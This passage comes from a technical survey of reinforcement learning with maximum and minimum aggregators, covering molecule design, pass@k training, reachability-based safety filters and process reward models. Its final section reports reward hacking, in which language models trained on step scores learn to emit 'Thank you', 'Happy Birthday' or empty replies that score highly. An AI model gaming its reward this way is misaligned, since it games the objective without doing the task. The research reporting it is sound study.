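The maximum suits tasks where only the best step matters, because lower rewards add nothing to the score. For example, a chemist modifying a molecule step by step in search of a drug needs only one of the resulting molecules to be good, and a robot that has to reach a certain spot needs to get there only once.

The discount still penalises delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a molecule that scores 8 at the fifth step counts as 8 × 0.9⁴ = 5.25, which is less than a score of 6 at the first step. An agent trained on the discounted maximum may therefore learn to make a slightly worse molecule sooner.

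### The learning rule of 2006 and 2020

After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ by a fraction of the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the estimate and a target computed from the observed reward and next state. For the discounted sum, this error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Quah and Quek replaced the addition with a maximum in 2006:

$$\max\big(r,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a).$$

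According to Nägele and colleagues, the rule was first tried on an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent has to decide when to stop, without enlarging the state or proving that the method converges. Gottipati and co-authors rediscovered the algorithm in 2020 and supplied a proof. Veviurko and colleagues instead describe the 2020 work as correcting a swapped average and maximum. Both accounts can be right, because a program that learns from one observed step at a time puts a single reward and a single next state into the formula. The swap therefore need not appear in the code, though it affects what the learned values mean.

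Gottipati and co-authors set out to maximise the expected maximum reward of an episode. As Veviurko and colleagues write it, their *max-Bellman operator* replaces every estimate with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max\big(r,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)\big].$$

This is the nested recursion from the discussion of random outcomes, which converges to the expected discounted maximum only when nothing is random.

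The result also depends on whether the average is taken inside or outside the maximum. The 2020 contraction proof for a fixed policy uses $\max(r, \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q])$, with the average inside. Suppose a step with reward 5 leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, without discounting. Averaging inside gives max(5, 5) = 5, while averaging outside gives the correct value, (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. Q-learning also approaches 7.5, because it averages its targets over many observed steps. But if the random transition happens one step later, the next state already has an average value of 5, and both versions give 5 instead of the correct 7.5. Cui and Yu showed in 2023 that the method is guaranteed to find the best policy only in deterministic environments.

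### A test on molecule design

Gottipati and co-authors tested the rule on simulated drug design. The state is a molecule, and an action consists of a type of chemical reaction and a second ingredient. The simulator predicts the product, which becomes the next state, and a scoring program gives the reward. Each action leads to one product, so the problem with random transitions hardly arises.

The starting molecules came from a catalogue of about 150,000 building blocks. The team changed the target in an existing algorithm for this task from a sum to a maximum. The table gives the best score each method found in 400,000 steps. QED measures how much a molecule resembles known drugs, clogP measures how readily it dissolves in fat, and the last three rows give predicted activities against targets involved in HIV infection.

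| Score | Best building block | Random search | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QED | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| clogP | 5.51 | 8.86 | 27.22 | 27.60 |
| Reverse transcriptase | 7.49 | 7.65 | 7.89 | 7.97 |
| Integrase | 6.71 | 7.25 | 7.55 | 7.67 |
| CCR5 | 8.63 | 8.79 | 9.05 | 9.20 |

Optimizing the maximum gives results 1 to 2% higher than optimizing the sum on four scores. On QED, both methods only match a molecule already in the catalogue, so that score doesn't distinguish them. The average of the 100 best molecules is less sensitive to a single lucky find. Optimizing the maximum raises this average from 7.16 to 7.51 for integrase and from 8.96 to 9.06 for CCR5, but both methods average 7.81 for reverse transcriptase.

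This is modest evidence for the maximum. Its performance was sensitive to the discount factor, and the best factor differed between scores, so users have another setting to tune. The scores are also predictions. A clogP of 27 is far above 5, the usual rule-of-thumb limit for drugs taken by mouth. The sum produced an equally implausible value, so changing the aggregator doesn't fix a reward function that keeps rising outside the useful range.

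### Carrying the best reward so far

To make the method correct under randomness, Veviurko and colleagues give the agent one more number, $y$, which records the best reward so far. The value function becomes

$$\hat v_\pi(s,y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(y, G)\big],$$

where $G$ is the discounted maximum of the rewards still to come. With $y = 0$ at the start and no negative rewards, this is exactly the expected discounted maximum of the episode. After a reward $r$, the number changes to

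$$y' = \frac{\max(r,y)}{\gamma},$$

and the value satisfies

$$\hat v_\pi(s,y) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max\big(y',\, \hat v_\pi(s',y')\big)\big].$$

Dividing the old reward by $\gamma$ converts it into the next step's units, as it does for the stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues add to the state.

In the earlier counterexample, a reward of 6 comes before a choice between two gambles. If $\gamma$ is now 0.8, then $y' = 6/0.8 = 7.5$ after the 6, so only a reward above 7.5 can still improve the score.

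| Gamble | Better of $y'$ and the reward | Average | Value at the start (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | 12 or 7.5 | 9.75 | **7.8** |
| 9 or 7 | 9 or 7.5 | 8.25 | 6.6 |

Scoring the whole sequences gives the same result. For the first gamble, the discounted maximum is either 9.6 or 6, for an average of 7.8. An agent that arrives at the choice with $y = 0$ should take the second gamble, because it then averages 8 and the first averages 6.

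Veviurko and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction and that the true value function is its fixed point. They prove the same for the optimality version, which takes the best action at every combination of state and $y$. The $y'$ in the maximum is needed because without it a value of 0 everywhere would also solve the equation.

A value function of this kind contains the full distribution of the future maximum. For a gamble that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability, $\hat v$ is $(10 + y)/2$ for every $y$ between 0 and 10. Its slope in $y$ is 1/2, the probability that the gamble gives no more than $y$. The program thus learns the distribution without storing it explicitly, but it must learn values for many different $y$.

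Veviurko and colleagues note that any bounded reward function can meet the requirement that rewards be non-negative, presumably by adding a constant to every reward. With a discounted maximum, adding a constant can change which policy is best. For $\gamma = 0.8$, the reward sequence 1, 2 scores 1.6 and the sequence 1.5, 0 scores 1.5. Adding 5 to each reward changes the scores to 6 and 6.5, which reverses the order.

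Many current algorithms adjust a neural network that represents the policy directly. They need an estimate of the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's parameters $\theta$ to improve the objective. For the expected discounted maximum, Veviurko and colleagues prove that this direction is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat q(s,a,y)\; \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s,y)\,\big],$$

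where $\hat q$ is the value of taking action $a$ first, and the average is over the states, values of $y$ and actions that the policy produces, with later steps discounted. The formula has the same form as for the sum, except that the policy and its values now depend on $y$. They used it to adapt PPO and TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. In PPO the only change to the learning calculation is that the program judges actions by maxima instead of sums.

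### Why a goal is easier to learn with the maximum

Goal-reaching tasks often have *sparse* rewards, meaning the agent gets nothing until it succeeds. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, but an agent may collect those and never reach the goal. Veviurko and colleagues study this problem with a chain of five states, $s_0$ to $s_4$. The agent can move left, stay or move right. Every transition into $s_4$, including staying there, gives a reward of 1. Every transition into $s_2$ gives $x$, a number between 0 and 1, and all other transitions give 0.

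Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $x = 0.5$. With the discounted sum, staying in $s_2$ forever is worth 5 and going on to $s_4$ is worth 9. With the discounted maximum, these values are 0.5 and 0.9. Both aggregators favour the goal, but a program may need much more experience to learn this with one than with the other.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the program rarely sees a transition into $s_4$. With the sum, the estimate for staying in $s_2$ soon approaches 5. The estimate for staying in $s_4$ should reach 10, but it rises only when the program sees that transition, first to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71. It takes seven such updates, and then an update of the step from $s_3$ into $s_4$, before the estimate for leaving $s_2$ exceeds the estimate for staying, at 5.13 compared with 5. With the maximum, one update of the step into $s_4$ gives it its final value of 1, and leaving $s_2$ is then worth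 0.9. If the program misses nine out of ten transitions into $s_4$, the seven updates for the sum take 70 passes on average, and the one update for the maximum takes ten.

In their experiment, Veviurko and colleagues skipped updates for transitions into $s_4$ with probability 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. At the higher probabilities, learning with the maximum reached the optimal policy in significantly fewer passes than learning with the sum. They attribute this to *bootstrapping*, the use of one estimate to compute another. With the sum, the target keeps changing until the next state's estimate settles. With the maximum, the target is the reward whenever it is at least as large as the discounted estimate of what follows.

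The maximum can also correct a badly shaped reward. If the episode ended on arrival at $s_4$, moving on would have a discounted sum of only 0.9, compared with 5 for staying in $s_2$, so the best policy under the sum would never finish. Under the maximum, moving on is still better, with a value of 0.9 compared with 0.5 for staying.

Veviurko and colleagues conclude that a designer only has to give better states larger rewards and the goal the largest. With a discount, the goal must also be close enough for its discounted reward to remain the largest. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the goal were seven steps beyond the reward of 0.5, its reward of 1 would count as 0.9⁷ = 0.48, and the agent would have no reason to go there. The maximum lets an agent make faster use of a reward once it has found one, but doesn't help it find the first.

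### Mazes and robot arms

Veviurko and colleagues then tested whether the advantage carries over to larger tasks. They used two simulated mazes in which the agent steers a ball by accelerating it, for 1,000 steps per episode. The goal is always in the same place in the first maze and is randomly in one of two places in the second. They measured the fraction of episodes in which the ball reached the goal.

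The researchers compared six reward functions: a sparse reward, a reward based on straight-line distance, and four based on the shortest path through the maze. The shortest-path rewards increase toward the goal and appear at every $k$-th cell along the path, with $k$ from 1 to 4. Versions of PPO and TD3 trained on the maximum learned with all four, while the standard versions tended to get stuck when the rewards were farther apart. This comparison is fairly convincing because the researchers tuned the steepness of the shortest-path reward on the standard algorithms, with ten runs per setting. Results with the sparse reward were inconsistent because the agents did not explore enough, and results with the straight-line reward depended heavily on the layout of the maze.

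The extra number $y$ may contribute to the result. An agent keeps credit for a reward it has already collected, so it loses nothing by leaving a mediocre spot. If it knows of nothing better, though, it has no reason to leave. Veviurko and colleagues suggest that exploration, such as PPO's bonus for varied actions, gets the agent moving in that case.

One experiment tested the correction for randomness by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones in a maze that used the shortest-path reward with $k = 3$. TD3 with the augmented state solved the maze, while TD3 with the 2020 rule was highly inconsistent.

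The last test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to push a puck to a target or slide it to one beyond the arm's reach. The reward was minus the distance between puck and target. Standard TD3 failed completely in both tasks, whereas the version with the maximum learned to reach the target. Standard methods were already known to need special techniques for these tasks, so the test is hard, but standard TD3 is a weak baseline. The success measure also suits the maximum, because an episode counts as a success if the puck reaches the target at any point, even if it then slides past. That would not be good enough if the puck had to stay there.

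### Searching for the best state

In many searches, the agent modifies an object step by step, and the reward is the improvement at each step. The best object is then the one with the highest *running total* of rewards, so the agent should not maximise the largest single reward. For example, if the cost of a design goes from 10 to 12, then 7, then 9, the rewards are −2, 5 and −2. The best design found is 3 better than the first, which equals the highest running total, whereas the largest reward is 5 and the sum of all the rewards is 1.

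This objective also has a simple recursion, which starts at 0 and applies the update $\max(0, r + m)$, where $r$ is the reward and $m$ is the best further improvement. Working backward through the example gives 0, 5 and 3. A larger $m$ never gives a smaller result, so backward planning works in a deterministic environment without extra information in the state.

Nägele and colleagues train agents on this objective by rewarding only improvements on the best design so far. The agent doesn't have to learn when to stop, and it receives no penalty for temporarily making the design worse. In a small test environment with episodes of ten steps, their agent learned much faster than one trained on the sum. Its gradient estimates were less noisy early in training and pointed in a somewhat different direction.

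They also tried larger problems from quantum computing. When simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, PPO with the sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as with the new objective. For quantum error correction, they compared the average improvement over all of training. It was 3% to 62% higher with the new objective in five tasks that involved preparing a given quantum state. In five tasks that involved finding new codes, the difference was at most about 0.2%. In episodes of many hundreds of steps, learning was slow at first, probably because an untrained agent mostly makes the design worse and so receives a reward of 0 at nearly every step.

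### The best of several attempts

Some recent methods for training language models also maximise the best result, but across separate attempts. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers a maths or programming problem and a checker scores the complete answer, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual objective, as in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), is the average reward over problems and answers. Another is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, this is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

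The two objectives can rank models differently. Take two problems and two models with these chances of a correct answer:

| Model | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | **45%** | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | **98%** |

Real models can show a similar reversal. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites experiments by Yue and co-authors in which the original model overtook the model trained by reinforcement learning as $k$ grew. Other researchers link this to a loss of diversity in the trained model's answers.

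Training directly on pass@k changes how much weight each problem gets. The gradient of the objective is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times the gradient of $p$. With $k = 8$, this factor is 3.8 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one that it solves 90% of the time. Further practice on problems that the model almost always solves within eight attempts therefore barely improves the objective.

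*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) transforms the rewards so that a standard training program can optimize the new objective, and reports that the method preserves diversity and solves more problems. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) notes that most earlier methods assumed rewards of 0 or 1 and answers from the current version of the model. It studies *max@k*, the expected best reward among $k$ answers, and covers training on answers from older versions. With graded rewards, the policy with the best *max@k* can differ from the one with the best average reward, even on a single problem. For example, a policy that always scores 6 has a higher average than one that scores 10 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 5. With two answers, however, the second policy's best score averages 7.5, while the first policy's is still 6.

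A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the metric lenient and notes that it approximates the result of picking the best answer only if a good reward model is available to pick it. Reliable tests make it easy to pick out a correct program, but a model that scores essays may pick the wrong one.

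None of this requires a new Bellman equation. Each answer is an episode with a single reward at the end, and without discounting, the sum, maximum, minimum and mean of one reward are equal. The maximum applies afterwards, to the scores of $k$ separate episodes. Because the attempts are independent, the state for one answer doesn't need to include the scores of the others. If the model instead received each score before making the next attempt, the attempts would become steps of a single episode. The best choice could then depend on the best score so far, so the state would have to include it.

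## Objectives that count only the worst step: the minimum and safety constraints

A route through a network carries data only as fast as its slowest link. If the links carry 9, 4 and 7 megabits per second, the route carries 4, and upgrading the first link from 9 to 20 would not change that. The minimum is the natural aggregator for such *bottleneck* problems. It also expresses rules such as "never let this quantity fall below zero", because the minimum over all steps is negative exactly when the quantity is negative at some step.

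### Routing by the slowest link

Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, replace the addition in Q-learning's target with a general operation $g$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow g\big(r,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Repeated updates converge to a single answer from any initial guess if

$$|g(a,b) - g(a,c)| \le |b-c|,$$

so that changing the second input never changes the result by more. The discount then supplies the contraction. The minimum meets this condition and preserves order, so in a deterministic environment the answer also gives the best policy. The same holds for $g(a,b) = 1/(1/a + 1/b)$ with positive inputs, which gives the harmonic mean when the number of steps is fixed. This is the correct average for speeds, since a car that covers two equal stretches at 60 and 30 km/h averages 40, not 45.

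For routing, the state is the current node, an action is the next link, and the reward is that link's rate. The discount favours short episodes, and therefore short routes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route of four links at 9 each scores 9 × 0.9³ = 6.56, which is less than the score of a single link at 7, although the longer route is faster.

Cui and Yu's larger test is an ad hoc wireless network, in which devices relay each other's data and transmissions on the same frequency interfere. One agent builds the route for each flow of data. At every hop, it measures the distance to the nearest devices on each frequency band, their distance from the destination, their direction and the interference, then chooses the next device and the band. An earlier method, in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020), completes the route first and then sets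 each hop's target to the signal quality of the worst link from there onward. With the minimum in the update, an agent can learn from single hops, including hops it made under an older policy. Cui and Yu report noticeably faster and more stable learning than with whole-route estimates. Their optimality guarantee doesn't cover this problem, because each agent sees only part of the network.

They also tried CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The usual reward is 1 for every step, but they used −1 when the pole tips more than 12 degrees and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The resulting agent was competitive. This is weak evidence for the minimum, because the discounted minimum equals the discounted sum when a sequence has a single −1 and otherwise zeros. If the pole falls at the eleventh step, both are −0.95¹⁰ ≈ −0.60. The two objectives differ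 in their other exercise, the video game Breakout, because the agent can miss several balls and the discounted minimum counts only the next miss.

### The worst margin along a path

Control engineers use the minimum to work out from which states a machine can still avoid an accident, a method known as *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. The designer supplies a *margin function* $h(s)$, which is negative in failure states and positive in safe ones. The value of a state is the worst margin on the best available path, and in a deterministic environment it satisfies

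$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

*CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, builds on this equation. A *safety filter* lets another program control the robot and overrides that program when its next action would lead to a state with a negative value.

Suppose a car drives toward a wall. At each step the driver can keep the speed or reduce it by 1, and the car then moves a number of metres equal to its speed. The margin is the distance to the wall.

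| Distance and speed | Margins under full braking | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m, speed 3 | 5, 3, 2, 2, … | 2 |
| 2 m, speed 3 | 2, 0, −1, −1, … | −1 |

The second car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Its margin is 2 and its value is −1.

Without a discount, the equation is not a contraction, so a wrong initial guess can persist. For example, if a program starts with a guess of −5 for a car parked 2 m from the wall, a crash still appears unavoidable after every pass.

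### Discounting the chance of continuing

Multiplying later margins by $\gamma$ would restore the contraction, but every state from which the agent can stay safe forever would have a value of 0. The sign would still distinguish these states from unsafe ones, because $\gamma^t h$ is negative exactly when $h$ is. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that leads to a crash 100 steps later also has a value of almost 0, so a small error in a neural network's estimate can make that state look safe.

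In 2019, Fisac and co-authors discounted the chance of continuing instead of the margins. Imagine that the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. If it ends now, the worst margin is $h(s)$. If it continues, the worst margin is either $h(s)$ or something lower later on. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

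The next state's value appears only inside the minimum, so changing it changes the result by at most $\gamma$ times as much, which makes the equation a contraction. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A car parked 2 m from the wall now has a value of 2 for every $\gamma$. Adding a constant to all margins adds the same constant to all values, so the choice of zero no longer affects which action ranks highest.

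This discount has its own fault, which is optimism. The current margin $h(s)$ is never lower than the minimum in the second term, so mixing it in can only raise the value. For the car that can't stop in time, the calculation runs backward from −1 to $-\gamma$ and then to

$$2(1-\gamma) - \gamma^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, this value is −0.24, which correctly indicates danger. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 0.75, so the program classifies a car that is certain to crash as safe. The sign changes at about $\gamma = 0.73$.

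The imagined random ending also makes this a nested recursion, which averages at every step even when the environment is deterministic. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted equations become contractions by changing the meaning of the original problem. It proposes an operator intended to keep that meaning, and in its numerical experiments the boundary between positive and negative values closely matches a conventional solver's.

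### Reaching a target without failing on the way

A robot can usually stay safe by not moving. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a second function $\ell(s)$, which measures progress toward a target. In the sign convention used here, the opposite of theirs, $\ell$ is positive inside the target and negative outside. The value of a path is

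$$\max_{\tau}\; \min\big\{\ell(s_\tau),\; h(s_0),\; h(s_1),\; \dots,\; h(s_\tau)\big\}.$$

The maximum picks the best moment to count as the arrival, and the minimum makes every failure up to that moment count. What happens afterwards is irrelevant. The corresponding Bellman equation has a maximum nested inside a minimum:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

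To discount it, Hsu and colleagues use the same imagined random ending:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(s), h(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

In this example, a path of four states enters the target at the third state and fails at the fourth. The values in the table are computed from the bottom row up.

| State | $h$ | $\ell$ | $V$, no discount | $V$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $V$, $\gamma = 0.8$ |
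|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Discounting now makes the values conservative, because an early ending counts as failing to reach the target, whereas before it counted as survival. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the first state therefore has a negative value although the robot can reach the target from it. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with favourable values never includes one from which the task is impossible, that this set grows with $\gamma$, and that under mild conditions it approaches the true set.

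The proof concerns the exact solution. With a neural network, they measured how often a state that the network classed as a success ended in failure when the learned policy ran, and how often the reverse happened:

| Task | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game with two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

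A false success is the dangerous error, and it was the more common one in all four tasks. To prevent it, the program simulates the learned policy from the next state before each action and permits the action only if the simulation succeeds. For the two cars, this reduced false successes to zero by construction, provided the simulator is accurate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that learned values need many samples, which makes safety hard to guarantee while the agent is learning.

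Hsu and colleagues also compared their reach-avoid objective with a discounted sum on a task where a point drifts upward and must steer around obstacles to reach a box. The sum worked only with a well-chosen collision penalty, and even then the paths often passed close to the obstacles. With two thin obstacles, agents trained on the sum failed from most positions behind them, while the reach-avoid agent succeeded from almost every position where success was possible. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum being only a proxy for the task. The discount factor may also have contributed, since it was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the reach-avoid objective. At 0.95, the reward for reaching a target 50 steps away is discounted to less than 8% of its value.

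### Differences above the minimum

A worst-step objective ignores every difference above the minimum. The sequences 3, 3, 3 and 3, 9, 9 have the same score, so after the first 3 an agent gains nothing by raising the later rewards to 9. This is correct for a network path limited by its slowest link, because spare capacity on the other links is of no use. For a delivery robot, however, a safe trip that delivers no parcels scores the same as one that delivers them all, as long as their worst safety margins are equal. The reach-avoid objective adds a target, but it still can't express that the robot should deliver as many parcels as possible or save energy on the way.

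Designers therefore usually keep the sum of rewards as the task objective and handle safety separately. One common method, the *constrained Markov decision process*, maximises this sum subject to a limit on the average total cost of violations, but the average can stay within the limit even when rare episodes go badly wrong. A safety filter checks each state, but it is separate from the policy that does the task. If the policy repeatedly heads for the edge of the safe region, the filter interrupts it each time, which makes a robot move jerkily.

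### One equation for reward and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine a sum and a minimum in one equation. Let $Y(s,a)$ be the safety value of taking action $a$ and then following the agent's current policy, computed with the discounted safety equation. The joint value is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),\, h(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\; Y(s,a)\Big\}.$$

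Inside the second minimum, rewards accumulate as usual until their total reaches the safety value, which acts as a cap. If the margin and the cap are both large enough, the minima have no effect and the equation becomes the ordinary one, $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max Q]$. If the action leads to failure, $Y$ is negative and no amount of reward can compensate. (The full version includes an adversary that disturbs the agent after seeing its action, so the equation takes the worst disturbance at every step.)

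The cap has to be high enough not to interfere with the choice between safe actions. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all margins by a factor $K$. Suppose the current margin is 2 before scaling and $\gamma = 0.8$, and treat the next states' values as given:

| Action | Reward | Value of next state | Safety value | $Q$ with $K=1$ | $Q$ with $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 3 | 10 | −1 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
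| Slow | 1 | 4 | 2 | **1.8** | 4.2 |
| Fast | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | **6.4** |

The agent rejects the reckless action in both cases. With $K = 1$, it chooses the slow action because it has the higher cap, although the fast action is also safe and earns more. With $K = 5$, it chooses the fast action.

The safety values $Y$ depend on the policy, the policy depends on the joint values $Q$, and $Q$ depends on $Y$. Each equation is a contraction when the other's values are fixed, but the two together may not be, because a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the best action and make $Y$ jump. The program therefore updates $Y$ faster than $Q$, so that $Y$ has nearly settled for the current policy before that policy changes much.

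For finite state spaces, Rao and colleagues prove that once the joint values are close enough to a set whose policies are all safe, the idealised learning process stays close and approaches that set exponentially. If learning does end up there and $K$ is at least

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

the values converge to those of the policy with the highest return among all safe ones. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that these safe policies have in any safe state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor must be at least 1,010. If some safe policy has no margin to spare, $\delta$ is 0 and no finite factor is enough for this theorem. The theorems don't establish that learning gets close to the safe set from any starting point, and they don't promise safety during training.

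Both equations average over next states inside the minimum, which can make an unsafe action appear safe when transitions are random. Suppose the margin is 10 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with a safety value of 10 or one with −1. The average is 4.5, so the action appears safe although it leads to failure half the time. The proofs exclude such cases by assuming that, for every action that might leave the safe set, the safety value under some disturbance lies below a fixed negative number. If the environment meets this assumption, which a designer has to check, the agent stays safe with probability 1.

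*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles randomness with a sum instead. The agent receives 1 when it first safely reaches a base set of states, and nothing if it fails on the way. Without a discount, the expected sum equals the probability of arriving safely, so a gamble that fails half the time scores 0.5. This objective doesn't measure how close the agent came to failing.

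For continuous tasks, Rao and colleagues train neural networks with a method called JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated robots under adversarial disturbances, with five training runs each and 300 test episodes per run. They compared it with a safety filter and three methods that limit average cost. Two of these, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, adjust a penalty during training. The third, PCPO, moves each policy update back inside the limit. The table gives the average reward for four of the robots, with the average cost of violations in brackets.

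| Robot | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,374 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 850 (0.01) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 453 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0) | 1,000 (0) | 35 (1.00) | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0) |

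JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03. It had the highest reward on six of the 11 robots, and on four of the other five, the methods that beat it violated the constraints. The filter was about as safe on most robots but usually received much less reward. The setting may favour JointSAC because it trains against an adversary, while the standard forms of the three cost-limiting methods don't.

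Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. In practice they tune $K$ by hand, setting it as high as numerical stability allows. The method also needs a continuous margin function and full knowledge of the state, which are hard to provide outside a laboratory.

### Scoring reasoning by its weakest step

A proof with one false step is wrong, so the minimum is a plausible aggregator for written reasoning. A *process reward model* is a neural network that scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. People who use such models to pick the best of many solutions often rank the solutions by their lowest step score. In training, however, the usual objective was the sum of the step scores.

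*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch causes *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. Its example is a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the calculation, and a later one contains an error. With the sum, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training would therefore make planning more likely and solving less likely, until the model only plans. With the paper's version of the minimum, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

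In their method, each step up to the worst one has the lowest score as its return, and later steps have a return of 0, since they no longer affect the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training program, they multiply each step score $r_i$ by a weight,

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

and add up the results as before. When $T$ is small, the worst step receives almost all the weight, so the sum is close to the minimum. They used $T = 0.1$.

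The rule works as intended when the worst step has a negative score. When all scores are positive, it can give a worse step a higher return. For example, after scores of 0.9 and 0.2, a last step that scores 0.1 is the worst and has a return of 0.1, while one that scores 0.5 has a return of 0. The lower score reduces the earlier steps' returns but increases the last step's own return.

Cheng and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent. The last column gives results for training that combined process rewards with checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

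| Model | Before training | Process rewards, minimum | Checked answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process rewards, but the five scores it lists average 48.3. Process rewards did about as well as rewards for checked answers, and training with them reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps. Most of the five-point gain from combining the two on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from a single competition set, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%.

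In a direct comparison of the aggregators, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. But when process rewards were the only signal, reward hacking began at step 270, and it eventually appeared in every such experiment. The accuracies in the table come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the later collapse.

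In the late failures, the model instead learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scored these replies highly because it scores each step without information about whether another follows. Taking the minimum can't correct this, because further steps can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a single harmless sentence with a high score does very well under this objective. Adding checked answers prevented this kind of hacking, because an empty reply never matches the correct solution.

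Later work offers partial support. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same minimum-based method with two other process reward models, one of them trained without human labels. With the label-free reward model, the smallest model scored four points higher on average than it did when trained with checked answers. But in some other runs the model hacked the reward so quickly that there was no usable model to evaluate, and with Qwen2.5-7B both reward models failed before training ended. How well the minimum works evidently depends on the quality of the step scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits the method with suppressing reward hacking, though Cheng and colleagues found only that it delays reward hacking. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes the return as the worst score still to come, but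 omits that the return is zero after the worst step.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead changes the reward function to tie each step's reward to the final result. In its experiments, ordinary process rewards rose quickly while the model's answers became repetitive and less accurate. The outcome-linked rewards avoided this.

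## Mean, variance and the Sharpe ratio

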